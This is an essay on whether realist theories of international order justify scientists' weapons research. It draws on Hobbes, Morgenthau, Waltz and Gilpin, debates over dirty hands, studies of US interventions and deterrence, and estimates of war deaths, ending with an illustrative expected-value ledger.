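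Bret Devereaux, a historian of the ancient world, argues in his ACOUP blog post *Fireside Friday, June 27, 2025 (On the Limits of Realism)* that realists tend to move from describing how states generally act to saying how states should act, without defending the moral assumptions this requires. His oldest example comes from the Greek historian Thucydides, whom many realists regard as their founder. When Athenian envoys told the people of Melos that the strong do what they will, they were trying to get the Melians to surrender. Devereaux adds that advising states to pursue power is pointless if realism is true, since they would do so anyway.

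The political scientist Hans Morgenthau (1978), in *Politics Among Nations*, has an answer to this. He compares actual foreign policy to a photograph and his theory to a painted portrait, which leaves out accidental details to bring out what is essential. Leaders often act irrationally, and Morgenthau says they ought to act rationally, because a rational policy keeps risks low. So he gives moral advice quite openly. (His "six principles" of realism, which contain this advice, first appeared in the book's second edition. Cristol (2009), in *Morgenthau vs. Morgenthau*, argues that people have misunderstood classical realism because they so often read the six principles out of context.)

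### Security without a ruler

The classic argument for putting security first comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes in *Leviathan*, published in 1651 after years of civil war. He argued that people without a common power over them live in a condition of war even when nobody is fighting, because the tendency to fight remains. Nobody farms or builds, since someone stronger may take the results. Hobbes also lists "no knowledge of the face of the earth", no arts and no letters among the effects. If he is right, science depends on security, and a physicist who values research has a reason to value whatever protects it.

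But Hobbes thought that states with no ruler above them were less badly off than people with none. He compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other, but said that this posture protects their subjects' work and so does not cause the same misery. This supports having an army more clearly than having the best army in the world.

Hobbes also gives reasons both for and against the claim that weakness invites attack. A man who builds a comfortable house and has only his own strength to defend it can expect others to join forces and take it. But people who fear each other may find it sensible to strike first, which Hobbes calls "anticipation". A new missile can therefore deter a neighbour who wants territory and alarm one who only wants to be safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Defensive realists think states mainly want to survive, whereas offensive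 realists think states want as much power as they can get, so they may disagree about whether the missile makes war less likely.

Hobbes's first law of nature is to seek peace as long as there is hope of getting it, and to use the advantages of war only when there is none. He also thought that people should give up some of their freedom to harm others if the others will do the same. A scientist who followed him would work on weapons while a rival was arming, but would support a treaty to stop arming if the rival could be trusted to keep it.

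The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought realism did not need Hobbes's and Morgenthau's claims about human nature. His *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988) notes that Morgenthau named two roots of conflict, scarce goods and the desire for power, and leaned towards the second. Waltz's own theory, neorealism, starts from the lack of a ruler over states. Even a state that wants only to survive has to prepare for war, because it cannot rely on anyone else. When critics called realism obsolete after the Cold War, Waltz accepted in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that a theory stops applying if its conditions change, but he did not think the spread of democracy had changed them. His reason, quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *The Relevance of Realism*, was that a state with no authority above it can never be certain that "today's friend will not be tomorrow's enemy".

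### Balance or dominance

Realists disagree about which distribution of power is stable. Waltz is the best-known defender of the balance of power. On this view, states respond to a threatening power by arming themselves or forming alliances, and war is less likely when no state can expect to win without heavy losses. Waltz thought that a world with two great powers was the safest, because each would watch the other closely and neither would depend much on its allies.

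Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), argued that order usually comes from one dominant state, which sets the rules and can enforce them. This order is in danger when economic or technical change lets a rising state catch up and gives it more to gain from a challenge. This fits rather well with Hobbes, who traced conflict between people to their equality. He argued that two people of equal ability have equal hopes of getting what they want, and that they become enemies if they want the same thing.

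The two theories conflict most sharply when rivals are close to equal. Waltz thinks rough equality can keep the peace, while Gilpin thinks it may be a warning of war, so their theories can justify different research. Suppose two nuclear-armed states can each retaliate after an attack. An engineer in the stronger state could make its submarines quieter, so that its missiles are harder to destroy, or could design interceptors to stop the other state's missiles. An engineer who believes in the balance of power should usually prefer the submarines, because good interceptors would threaten the rival's ability to retaliate. One who believes in dominance has a reason to build the interceptors, to keep the leading state ahead, but in the weaker state the same belief is a reason to do neither.

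They also disagree about secrecy. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, began passing information about the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union in 1944. He later said he had feared what the United States might do with a nuclear monopoly. Hall was trying to create a balance by sharing the kind of technical knowledge that a dominant power needs to keep to itself. Few realists would want individual scientists to make such decisions in secret. But the theory of the balance of power does not explain what was wrong with Hall's decision, so a critic has to appeal to his promises or to the risk that he had misjudged Stalin.

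Better technology doesn't always strengthen order. In the late 1970s the Soviet bloc had many more tanks in Europe than NATO did. Harold Brown, a physicist who was then US defense secretary, and William Perry, a mathematician who ran the Pentagon's research, funded stealth aircraft and precision weapons to offset this. The argument's fourth step is most convincing here, because technical superiority made up for inferior numbers. But the same weapons would have made the imbalance worse if the side with more tanks had also had them. Gilpin also warned that military and economic techniques spread to other states, so a scientist who strengthens a dominant power is probably only prolonging its lead.

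### What order is worth

The argument's fifth step depends on how much order matters compared with justice. Hedley Bull argued in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) that order among states is valuable because people need it to achieve other things, including justice. He allowed that some injustices may be bad enough to justify disturbing that order. He also thought that the main function of the balance of power was to preserve the system of independent states, and that this sometimes requires war. A scientist who helps maintain a balance is therefore not necessarily helping to prevent war.

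Great powers have also kept the balance at the expense of weaker countries. In 1772 Austria, Prussia and Russia each took part of Poland, partly so that none of them would gain too much on the others. *In Defense of Realism* (1997), by the political scientist David Hendrickson, quotes Frederick the Great of Prussia on the Austrian ruler Maria Theresa: "She wept, but she took." An engineer who improved Austria's cannon would have strengthened one side of a fairly stable balance, and Poles would have had good reason to object.

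States that benefit from the existing order also find it easier to respect. Hendrickson points out that the same interests that now lead a dominant state to defend existing borders once led it to conquer. When the League of Nations condemned Japan's invasion of Manchuria, Japan's delegate complained that the Western powers had won their territories at high-stakes poker and then decided that the only legitimate game was contract bridge. The complaint was historically fair, though it did not justify the invasion. A scientist who says that their state keeps order should be able to explain why people outside that state should want this order too.

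Bull belonged to the English School, a group of scholars who thought states form a society with common rules. An essay published by the Carnegie Council criticizes members of the school for letting moral duties give way to "vital" interests without explaining "how an interest can nullify an obligation". Hendrickson partly explains this by arguing that a political community's survival can matter more than other things because people need the community to live freely at all. That is a good reason to make exceptions when survival is at stake, but it does not cover access to oil or the fear of losing prestige, which governments also call vital.

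### Whether realism is a moral view

Some realists have encouraged the idea that they refuse to make moral judgements. Hobbes wrote that in a war of everyone against everyone "nothing can be unjust". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* quotes the British historian E. H. Carr's description of the realist view that no ethical standards apply to relations between states. Anyone who believes this cannot use the argument from order to justify weapons research, because two of the argument's steps are moral judgements. They can predict that governments will hire weapons designers, but they cannot say that the designers are right to accept.

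Hendrickson denies that realists need to be amoral. He describes realism as observations about human selfishness, the persistence of conflict and the limits of what leaders can achieve. These observations, he says, are not an ethical doctrine. Prudence does not supply one either, because leaders can act carefully whatever their aims. A conqueror, for example, can prudently wait to attack until his neighbour's army is busy elsewhere. Realists therefore have to add an aim, which for Hendrickson is the security and independence of the state.

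Hendrickson says the same about "necessity", the traditional excuse for terrible acts of state. A leader who says he had no choice has chosen to put his country's survival above the rule he broke. Hendrickson thinks this choice can be right, but only when survival really is in danger, and that moral and legal limits still apply in normal times. He admits that governments abuse the exception, because they easily persuade themselves that any threat to their security threatens their survival.

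Morgenthau sounds more like a consequentialist. He calls prudence, the weighing of the consequences of different political actions, the supreme virtue in politics. His example is Neville Chamberlain, who seems to have had better motives than Winston Churchill but whose policy helped to make the Second World War inevitable. Unlike a consequentialist, however, a realist leader need not count everyone's interests equally. If a weapon would save 1,000 citizens of the state that builds it but kill 3,000 foreigners, a consequentialist would reject it, while a leader who puts fellow citizens first might not. Realists do sometimes count everyone. Hendrickson thinks most of them would allow leaders to break the rules of war if this greatly reduced total suffering, and he counts Japanese as well as American lives when he discusses Hiroshima.

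Morgenthau and Hendrickson are best read as defending an ethic of office, in which leaders have special duties because they are entrusted with other people's safety, much as a lawyer is entrusted with a client's interests. Hendrickson says leaders' primary obligation is to their own people, and Pfaff similarly bases the duty to develop new military technology on the state's promise to protect its citizens.

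This ethic can be quite restrained. In *Power and Order*, Valerie Morkevičius argues that realists and just war theorists share assumptions about the international system and several ways of reasoning, but that just war theorists permit many more kinds of war because they want to achieve justice. In Colgate University's *Professor Valerie Morkevicius discusses the ethics of war in her new book*, she says that a realist version of just war ethics would lead to "fewer wars, and with more limited ends". Prominent realists opposed the American wars in Vietnam and Iraq. A scientist who accepts realism might therefore work on a submarine that deters attack but turn down work on equipment for overthrowing foreign governments.

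### Dirty hands

Some philosophers agree with realists that leaders must sometimes do terrible things, but insist that these acts are still wrong. This is the problem of dirty hands. Michael Walzer gave it its modern form in 1973, with the example of a politician who orders the torture of a suspected terrorist to save hundreds of people. He later allowed such acts only when a whole community's survival is at stake. He thought Britain's bombing of German cities met that standard early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory seemed likely, but not later.

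The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the dirty hands view from realism. Realists often treat morality as irrelevant to some political decisions, whereas believers in dirty hands think it is relevant but can be overridden. A leader with dirty hands should therefore feel remorse, which a realist may not feel. The philosopher Kai Nielsen thought the idea of dirty hands was a confusion. He argued that an act is right if it is the lesser evil, and that a leader who feels guilty about it is not actually guilty.

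Walzer's later standard would excuse very little weapons research. Physicists who joined the atomic bomb project because they feared a German bomb could plausibly say that their communities' survival was at stake, but an engineer in a safe country who improves an existing missile cannot. A new weapon also often takes ten years or more to develop, so the emergency would usually have to be foreseeable long before it came. The engineer might rightly argue that such work must begin before an emergency, but that is an argument from prudence, and Walzer's exception was for present danger.

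### From the state to the scientist

Even if a leader may do something terrible to protect a country, it does not follow that a scientist may help, let alone that she must. Morgenthau himself writes that an individual may say "let justice be done, even if the world perish", but that a state may not say this on behalf of the people in its care. He also borrows Abraham Lincoln's distinction between an "official duty" and a "personal wish". A university physicist has no official duty to protect the country, so by Morgenthau's own principles she may refuse to design a warhead even if the government is right to want it.

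This permission has a limit, because Morgenthau is talking about people who sacrifice *themselves* for a principle. A physicist who gives up a good salary does that, but if her refusal left the country without radar during an invasion, her neighbours would suffer too. Hobbes set a similar limit. Later in *Leviathan*, he says that a man whom the sovereign orders to fight may refuse without injustice if he sends a capable soldier in his place, but that everyone who can bear arms must help when the country's defence needs them all at once.

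An official's position also differs from a scientist's in more practical ways. A head of government has to decide one way or the other, usually has secret intelligence, and may have to answer to voters. Scientists could reasonably defer to the government for these reasons, but only if officials are honest with them. Groves, however, tried to keep news of Germany's failed bomb project from spreading at Los Alamos.

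In October 1945 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, told President Truman that he felt he had blood on his hands. By Truman's later account, he replied that the blood was on his own hands. The decision to use the bomb had been Truman's, but Oppenheimer had knowingly supplied it, and in June he and three other scientists had advised the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to using it. When a president accepts responsibility for a decision, the people who made it possible are still responsible for their part.

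The argument therefore needs a further reason for the scientist to help. The duty to reduce harm that Galliott defends in his debate with Forge could be one. He bases it on a "realist social contract view", which holds that it is unreasonable for designers to withdraw because states settle their hardest disputes by force. This connects the state's needs to the designer's choice. But a duty to reduce harm is not a duty to strengthen one's own state, and Galliott still has to show that the two coincide in a particular case.

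### When scientists on every side use the argument

A Russian or Chinese engineer can also say that no authority rules over states, that weakness invites attack and that their country needs better weapons. Forge quotes Kalashnikov consoling himself that he had been protecting his country, and an American rifle designer could have said the same.

But the argument can defeat its own purpose if everyone acts on it. Suppose two rival states can each develop a new missile. The numbers below show how safe each state would be, with 4 the safest.

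| What happens | Safety of state A | Safety of state B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither develops the missile | 3 | 3 |
| Only A develops it | 4 | 1 |
| Only B develops it | 1 | 4 |
| Both develop it | 2 | 2 |

Engineers in A can see that developing the missile makes A safer whatever B does, because it raises A's safety from 3 to 4 if B holds back and from 1 to 2 if B develops one too. Engineers in B can reason the same way. If they all go ahead, both states end up at 2, when they could have stayed at 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

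Some weapons may make both sides safer. If two rival states build submarines that can survive an attack, each may fear a surprise attack less. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov later recalled that he and his colleagues had thought their work on the hydrogen bomb was necessary to achieve a balance in the world. On that view, American and Soviet physicists could approve of each other's work without contradiction, as long as neither side got too far ahead.

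Someone who thinks that one country's dominance keeps the peace cannot approve of scientists working for both that country's military and its rival's. If American dominance keeps the peace, a Chinese physicist should decline to work for the Chinese army, and if Chinese dominance would keep it better, an American physicist should decline to work for the Pentagon. Few people who use the argument seem willing to accept this when it counts against their own country. Morgenthau warned that nearly all nations are tempted to present their own ambitions as the moral purposes of the universe, and he thought that seeing every state as pursuing its interests would help people judge them all fairly. Devereaux suggests asking realists what compromise their view requires them to make. A scientist should be suspicious of her realism if it always supports taking the job she has just been offered.

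A treaty is the obvious way out of the prisoner's dilemma. Galliott argues that a ban on autonomous weapons would deprive armies of a defence against other autonomous weapons. Forge replies that if everyone agreed to the ban, there would be no such weapons, which would be good. Both can be right, because Galliott is objecting to a ban that only some states obey. Realists usually doubt that states will keep such agreements, but the more confident a scientist is that rivals are complying, the weaker her realist reason for working on the weapon.

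### Forge's reversal

Forge accepts the realist description of states and uses it to argue against weapons research. In *The Real Costs of War*, he says that just war theory is the best account of when war is right, but that governments rarely or never base their decisions on it. He finds it more plausible that they follow their own interests. If so, a government will use a weapon for aggression when that serves its interests. A weapons designer cannot be sure that this will not happen, so she cannot justify the work.

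This is a strong objection because it starts from the realist's own premise. Waltz says that today's friend may be tomorrow's enemy, and if so, a designer should not count on today's customer to stay friendly. In the 1970s the United States sold Iran dozens of F-14 fighters while the Shah was an ally, and within a few years they belonged to a hostile revolutionary government. Iran then used them largely to defend itself against an Iraqi invasion, so a change of owner does not always lead to aggression. A designer cannot rely on democracy to prevent aggression either, since Britain went on conquering colonies long after it had an elected parliament. A state that considers only harm to itself will also tend to give too little weight to the foreigners its weapons kill.

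The best realist reply is that a designer can rely on a state's interests even if she cannot trust its goodwill. A government that could expect nuclear retaliation has a strong reason not to attack another great power, whether or not its leaders care about justice. Forge's premise also applies to every other state. If states attack whenever it suits them, a country that stops improving its weapons depends on the restraint of neighbours that Forge says nobody can trust. A realist can therefore argue that mutual distrust is the reason to design weapons, and that it is unreasonable to demand an assurance of just use when nobody can give one.

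Forge could answer that interests change, and that a design may outlast the balance that once restrained its users. This is a serious problem for a rifle, which almost any army or militia can copy and use, but less so for a missile submarine, which few states can build and which is of little use for occupying a village. The realist reply is also much weaker when the likely targets cannot retaliate. A balance between great powers gives each a reason not to attack the others, but it may give none a reason to spare a small country with no powerful friends. The realist case for working on the submarine is therefore stronger than the case for working on an armed drone that will mostly fly over countries without air defences.

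## Whether stability can outweigh the harms of particular interventions

Critics charge that the realist argument, which is about military strength in general, lets scientists approve of an army as a whole without judging the particular wars in which it kills people. Grothendieck made this charge during the Vietnam War, in the essay that Master posted. He complained that scientists collaborate with an army even while it is fighting "the most savage wars". For example, a physicist who took a navy grant in 1968 could justify it to herself on the grounds that the navy kept the Soviet Union in check, without considering what its aircraft were doing in Vietnam.

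*Let's Defund the Pentagon, Too*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, accepts that countries will always need some soldiers, but compares American forces in their present form to "a chemotherapy that kills more people than it saves". This charge could in principle be tested against evidence.

Defenders of order have three replies. The first is that scientists may oppose a harmful war and still help to build the forces that deter attack. The second is that harmful wars happened because leaders ignored realist advice. The third is that harmful wars are an unavoidable cost of a system that saves more lives than it takes. The second and third replies cannot both be true of the same war, because a mistake that leaders could have avoided is not an unavoidable cost.

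### Opposing a war while continuing the research

Some weapons are easy to separate from the wars a country fights. American submarines have carried nuclear missiles since 1960 and have never fired one at an enemy. An engineer who worked on those missiles could oppose the wars in Vietnam and Iraq without contradiction, because the missiles played no direct part in either.

The forces that protect allies are harder to separate from the forces that intervene. *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces* (Frederick, Watts and colleagues, 2020) compared the kinds of forces the United States kept abroad with the disputes between states that followed. The study, from RAND, an American research organisation that does many studies for the armed services, found little or no sign of deterrence from ships and aircraft. The clearest signs were for heavy ground forces, such as tank brigades,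 which can also be used to invade.

Iraq is an example. In October 1994 Iraqi troops moved towards Kuwait, which Iraq had invaded four years earlier, and the United States rushed forces to the region. Using Iraqi records, Frederick and colleagues conclude that Saddam Hussein's government took the American ground troops especially seriously because, unlike air strikes, they might overthrow it. In 2003 American ground troops did overthrow it. An engineer who improved American tanks in the 1980s therefore contributed to both the protection of Kuwait and the invasion of Iraq, and the tanks helped protect Kuwait partly because they could be used to invade Iraq.

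Strong armed forces may also tempt a government to use them. *Introducing the Military Intervention Project* (Kushi and Toft, 2023) lists almost 400 US military interventions from 1776 to 2019, half of them since 1950 and more than a quarter since the end of the Cold War. The rate rose from roughly 2.4 a year between 1950 and 1990 to 3.4 a year afterwards. The list includes covert operations and threats or displays of force (Responsible Statecraft, 2022), so a warship that sails past a coast to intimidate a government can count as one intervention, as can the invasion of Iraq. It is therefore better evidence of how often American leaders turn to the military than of how much harm those interventions do.

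Earlier interventions alone do not seem to explain the rise in US interventions since 1990. *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention* (Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft, 2025) uses a statistical model that allows for the effect of past interventions on later ones, and still finds a significant increase once the United States no longer had an equal rival. Interventions also lead to more interventions. RAND's *The Past, Present, and Future of U.S. Ground Interventions* reports that the United States has been much more likely to intervene in a country if it had intervened there in the previous ten years.

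None of this proves that having the forces causes the interventions. O'Mahony, Priebe and colleagues found in *U.S. Presence and the Incidence of Conflict* that the United States starts more armed disputes when it has more troops abroad, but they point out that it may station troops where it already expects to fight. Even so, a scientist's wish that a government keep its tanks for deterrence gives her little reason to think it will.

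She can still protest against a war without hypocrisy while working on forces she thinks her country needs. But the government loses nothing from her opposition if she keeps working whatever it does. The reply is more convincing from a scientist who can say which war would make her stop.

### Wars that realists opposed

Morgenthau argued against the Vietnam War in print and on television, and the Johnson administration dropped him as a consultant in 1965. He thought the United States had no vital interest in who governed South Vietnam and fighting there would not contain China. In September 2002, 33 American scholars of international relations, many of them realists, including Waltz, paid for an advertisement in *The New York Times* against invading Iraq. They argued that the United States could deter Saddam Hussein even if he acquired nuclear weapons. They also warned that after an easy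 victory the United States would have to occupy a deeply divided country for many years.

Realists can therefore say that their theory did not call for these wars, and Kushi and Toft add a more general reason to think so. If the United States intervened mainly to protect its security, we would expect it to have intervened less after the Cold War, when it had no equal rival, but it intervened more. In Tufts Now's *U.S. Foreign Policy Increasingly Relies on Military Interventions* (2023), Toft says the country has since been pursuing "fewer and lower national interests".

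But some realists supported these wars. Henry Kissinger, probably the best-known realist to hold office, helped to direct the last years of the Vietnam War and later supported the invasion of Iraq. Officials also defended the Vietnam War with an argument about order. They reasoned that if the United States abandoned one ally, rivals would test its promises to the others. In March 1965 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, wrote that 70% of the American aim was to avoid a humiliating defeat, which would damage the country's reputation as a guarantor of its allies. He gave 10% to a better and freer life for the South Vietnamese. Morgenthau thought that a great power could leave a bad war and gain prestige, as France had after giving up Algeria.

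Both men were reasoning about power and reputation, and realism has no test that a reader in 1965 could have used to decide which of them was right. The realist exception for "necessity" could not have settled it either because, as Hendrickson admits, governments easily abuse it.

Even if every true realist would have opposed both wars, clearing the theory of blame, scientists give their weapons to a government that can ignore realists. The American government dropped Morgenthau and went on fighting for years. The advertisement of 2002 did not stop the invasion of Iraq six months later. A weapons engineer could have agreed with every word of it and still have known that the invasion would probably go ahead. To estimate what her work would do, she had to include the war she thought foolish. A realist who advises scientists to strengthen the state should therefore judge the state by what its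 leaders are likely to do, not by what a prudent leader would do.

### What the wars have cost

People who think that keeping order requires some harmful wars need to know how much harm those wars do. The most ambitious estimate comes from Costs of War, a research project at Brown University. It covers the wars in Afghanistan, Iraq, Pakistan, Syria, Yemen, Libya and Somalia that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to The Hill's *Post-9/11 wars' death toll estimated at 4.5M*, the project estimates that 906,000 to 937,000 people died directly in these wars.

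Costs of War's *How Death Outlives War* estimates that another 3.6 to 3.8 million people died indirectly, which brings the total to at least 4.5 million. They would have lived if war had not ruined the economy, closed hospitals, polluted the environment or led to more violence. For example, a child may die of diarrhoea because the local clinic has shut. Men are more likely to die in the fighting, and women and children from its effects.

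The project estimated indirect deaths by multiplying the direct deaths by four, an average that the Geneva Declaration Secretariat (2008) had suggested for recent conflicts. The Secretariat found that in most wars with good data, indirect deaths were between three and 15 times the direct ones. Multiplying by three would give a total of about 3.7 million deaths, and multiplying by 15 would give about 15 million. The right multiplier depends on how developed a country was before the war, how long the fighting lasted and how much aid arrived, so using the same one for Somalia and Syria is crude. Any such estimate also requires guessing how many people would have died in peacetime.

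Costs of War does not say who was to blame for the deaths, and it would be wrong to attribute all of them to American forces. The Syrian government and its allies killed more civilians than anyone else in Syria, and that war would have happened without the United States. But Iraqi militias, who did much of the killing in Iraq after 2003, would have had far less opportunity if the invasion had not destroyed the Iraqi state. A fair estimate of the invasion's harm has to include at least some of the deaths they caused.

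Some American interventions also seem to have been unnecessary. *Assessing Trade-Offs in U.S. Military Intervention Decisions* (Frederick, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2021), also from RAND, examined 286 wars and crises since 1945 in which American interests were strong enough to make intervention plausible. The United States started a new intervention in 50, already had substantial forces in the country in 64, and stayed out of the other 172. It achieved its political aims in about 60% of its interventions. When it stayed out, its interests improved more often than they deteriorated. In Costa Rica's civil war of 1948, American restraint helped neighbouring countries to arrange a settlement that lasted for decades.

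This makes it hard to call harmful wars unavoidable. However, the study measured success mainly by American interests, and the United States may have stayed out of crises that were likely to end well anyway. Judgments of some interventions also depend on when they are made. In Korea, the United States saved the South from defeat in 1950, but prolonged the war and probably increased the destruction. South Korea later became rich and democratic, so someone judging the intervention in 1953 would have seen a much worse result than someone judging it today.

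Other countries' wars also matter to the argument, since the point of order is to prevent them. The Peace Research Institute Oslo reviews conflicts each year in *Conflict trends*, using records that researchers at Uppsala University have kept for decades. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *World conflicts hit peak in 2025* (2026), the institute counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since 1946. Eight of these were between states, twice as many as the year before and also a record. About 245,000 people died, nearly 76,500 of them in attacks aimed at civilians. The newspaper describes 2025 as the third deadliest year since the Cold War, while Bartlett's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) gives almost the same number of deaths but describes it as the highest since 1994. The count for 2026, when the United States fought Iran,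 will not appear until next year.

These totals include only deaths from fighting and political violence, so they leave out most of the suffering that Costs of War tries to measure. It is also hard to tell from them what American forces caused or prevented. A critic can ask what order those forces are keeping if the number of wars between states is at a record high. A defender can answer that all eight conflicts together killed far fewer people than a war between the great powers would kill.

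### Evidence that armed forces prevent war

The best evidence that American troops deter conflict comes from the RAND studies. In the 2020 study, serious armed disputes occurred in about 3% of cases, and the risk was roughly half as high with the equivalent of about 100,000 heavy ground troops nearby. The researchers also found that about two-thirds of all international crises grew into major clashes or wars, but only a little more than a quarter did when the United States rushed forces to the region. No crisis escalated after the United States sent ground troops.

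These differences are large, but the troops may not have caused them. The result for heavy forces depends a good deal on Cold War Europe, where the United States had huge armies, close alliances and nuclear weapons at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The crisis figures come from only about two dozen deployments, and the United States could usually send ground troops only where it already had bases and other forces. The Cato Institute's *Do U.S. Bases Overseas Create Peace?* similarly criticizes work by O'Mahony and colleagues, who also found fewer wars between states where American troops were nearby. The institute has long wanted many overseas bases closed, but it is right that a correlation does not show what the bases caused.

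RAND did both studies for the US Army. When the Army pays for research that finds its heaviest units to be the best deterrent, readers have reason to want an independent check. Still, the researchers reported several findings that the Army may not have welcomed. Light ground troops inside an ally's borders were associated with more disputes, though this result came almost entirely from Japan. O'Mahony and colleagues found that nearby troops were associated with more low-level confrontations, such as threats and shows of force, but fewer wars. A separate RAND study, *Deterrence and Escalation in Competition with Russia*, concluded that stationing forces forward is seldom the main cause of outcomes.

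Nuclear weapons may have done more than troops to prevent war between the great powers. The economist Jacob Viner suggested in November 1945 that fear of nuclear strikes might make leaders determined to avoid war. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of newer criticism of nuclear deterrence theory, notes that no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945 and that conventional wars between nuclear-armed states have been extremely rare. Such states can still fight on a smaller scale, as India and Pakistan did in 2025.

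Officials have sometimes exaggerated this record. The Pentagon's 2018 *Nuclear Posture Review* included a chart in which war deaths, as a share of the world's population, fell sharply after 1945. *Wartime Fatalities in the Nuclear Era* (2022) found that nobody could reproduce the chart from its sources, and that its design was misleading. Each bar before 1900 covered a century, but later bars covered much shorter periods. If war killed a constant 0.01% of humanity each year, a hundred-year bar would show 1% and a ten-year bar would show 0.1%, so war would seem to have become ten times less deadly. With equal periods, deaths since 1945 look similar to those in many earlier times. The article adds that no count of deaths can show how many people would have died if nobody had invented nuclear weapons.

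### Whether the long peace is more than luck

The great powers have not fought an all-out war since 1945. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that this "long peace" was part of a real decline in violence. He thought the peace had causes, including trade, democracy and changing attitudes to war, though he did not promise it would last.

Critics think the absence of another world war since 1945 could be luck. If wars on that scale broke out at random, on average once every 50 years, the chance of none between 1945 and 2026 would still be about 20%. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset did a much more careful version of this calculation, using 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He found that long quiet periods were fairly common in a model in which the risk of war never changed. The peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years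 to be statistically convincing evidence that the risk had changed.

Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb reached a similar conclusion after studying two thousand years of violent conflict. A few gigantic wars account for a large share of all deaths, so the average number of deaths depends mostly on events that almost never happen. A few decades without such a war therefore provide little evidence about that average.

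In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller distinguished how often states start conflicts from how deadly those conflicts become. He found that states started fewer conflicts after the Cold War, but he saw no lasting decline in the tendency of wars to escalate. Williams, in the textbook chapter *Is War Less Deadly?*, repeats the analysis in a simpler form with a newer dataset and argues that Braumoeller's complicated model was unnecessary.

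These critics showed that the record is too short to tell whether the risk of a great war has changed, so the long peace does not prove that military strength works. Even if the peace is more than luck, deterrence is only one possible cause. Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar "Long Peace" Is Fragile* (2019) also mentions the spread of democracy, economic agreements and international organisations. A scientist who believes that weapons kept the peace needs evidence about weapons in particular, which means returning to the studies of troops and crises.

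### American dominance and its alternatives

Some defenders of American power make the broader claim that one dominant state keeps the others from fighting. *The Multipolarity Mirage*, a 2025 book review in Quillette, compares the United States after the Soviet collapse to Hobbes's Leviathan, the power that keeps everyone "in awe".

Stephen Brooks, John Ikenberry and William Wohlforth gave the best-known academic defence of this role in their 2012 article "Don't Come Home, America". They argued that American alliances calm regional rivalries, discourage countries such as Japan and South Korea from building nuclear weapons, and cost much less than critics suppose. They considered the invasion of Iraq an exception that this strategy did not require.

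Barry Posen, who had signed the advertisement against that invasion, replied at length in *Restraint* (2014). He argued that geography and nuclear weapons already make the United States very safe. In his view, American protection lets rich allies spend too little on their own defence, encourages some of them to take risks, and leads the United States into unnecessary wars. He wanted to withdraw many troops from abroad but keep control of the seas, the air and space. Defense Priorities (2025), a think tank that favours restraint, similarly argues that after the Cold War the country had far more power than its core security required, and used the surplus for new commitments and distant interventions.

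The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Hägerdal and colleagues suggest that dominance may lead the dominant state to intervene more without making the whole world more violent. If so, dominance could both draw the United States into needless wars, as Posen argues, and stop other people's wars, as his opponents argue. Scholars also define "stability" differently. *Unrest Assured* points out that Waltz at first included peace in the definition and later called this a mistake. Wohlforth then put peace back in. A distribution of power can therefore be stable, in the sense that it lasts, while the leading state repeatedly fights small wars.

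Both sides can also cite the record number of conflicts between states in 2025. Supporters of dominance can say that order is breaking down because American power has declined, while supporters of restraint can say that American power failed to prevent the breakdown. Gvalia and Lebanidze (2026) argue in *The Unipolar Delusion* that Washington acknowledges the return of rival great powers in its speeches but still acts as if nobody could challenge it. If so, that would seriously weaken the realist argument, because the United States would still intervene often but without the dominance that was supposed to prevent other wars.

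The debate matters to a scientist because the two strategies need different weapons. Posen's strategy would provide plenty of work for engineers who design submarines or satellites, but less for those who design armoured vehicles for occupying cities. But the RAND results suggest that tanks near an ally deter better than ships do. If that is right, Posen's strategy would mean fewer interventions but perhaps weaker protection for allies who did not replace the American tanks with their own.

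### An illustrative ledger

The expected-value calculation used earlier for one project can also be applied to a whole military. Suppose a country's forces cut the yearly chance of a war that would kill 10 million people from 1% to 0.9%. This 0.1-point reduction saves an average of 10,000 lives a year (0.001 × 10,000,000). If the same forces also cause 15,000 deaths a year through interventions, they cause 5,000 more deaths a year than they prevent. To break even, they would have to cut the chance of the war by 0.15 points.

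Nobody can measure a difference that small. No war has killed 10 million people since 1945. If the yearly chance of such a war is 0.9%, the probability of getting through 80 years without one is 49%. If the chance is 0.85%, the probability is 51%. The absence of such a war since 1945 is therefore almost equally likely whether the forces cause a net loss of 5,000 lives a year or save as many lives as they take. To tell these two rates apart by counting wars, historians would need something like 100,000 years of records, and the world would have to stay much the same throughout.

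In the RAND results, heavy troops seem to go with half the risk of serious disputes. If they also halved the risk of the great war, from 1% to 0.5% a year, they would save 50,000 lives a year, which would easily outweigh 15,000 deaths. But most of the disputes in the data were nothing like a world war, and the troops may not have caused the halving. And if the starting risk were only 0.2% a year, the forces would have to remove three-quarters of it to offset the 15,000 deaths.

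The estimate of harm is just as uncertain. The Costs of War total of 4.5 million deaths covers about 22 years, or roughly 200,000 deaths a year. The table shows how much the yearly chance of a great war would have to fall to balance different estimates of the harm one country's forces cause.

| Deaths the forces cause each year | Break-even cut if the great war would kill 10 million | Break-even cut if it would kill 100 million |
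|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 0.15 points | 0.015 points |
| 20,000 (a tenth of the Costs of War total) | 0.2 points | 0.02 points |
| 100,000 (half of that total) | 1 point | 0.1 points |

In the bottom row, if the great war would kill 10 million, the forces would have to eliminate a 1% risk completely. Counts of the dead can also have errors larger than the gap between 10,000 and 15,000. IHME's *Fifty years of violent war deaths from Vietnam to Bosnia* describes a study that asked households in 13 countries about relatives who had died in war. For 1995 to 2002, media reports and similar sources recorded only about a third of the deaths that the surveys indicated.

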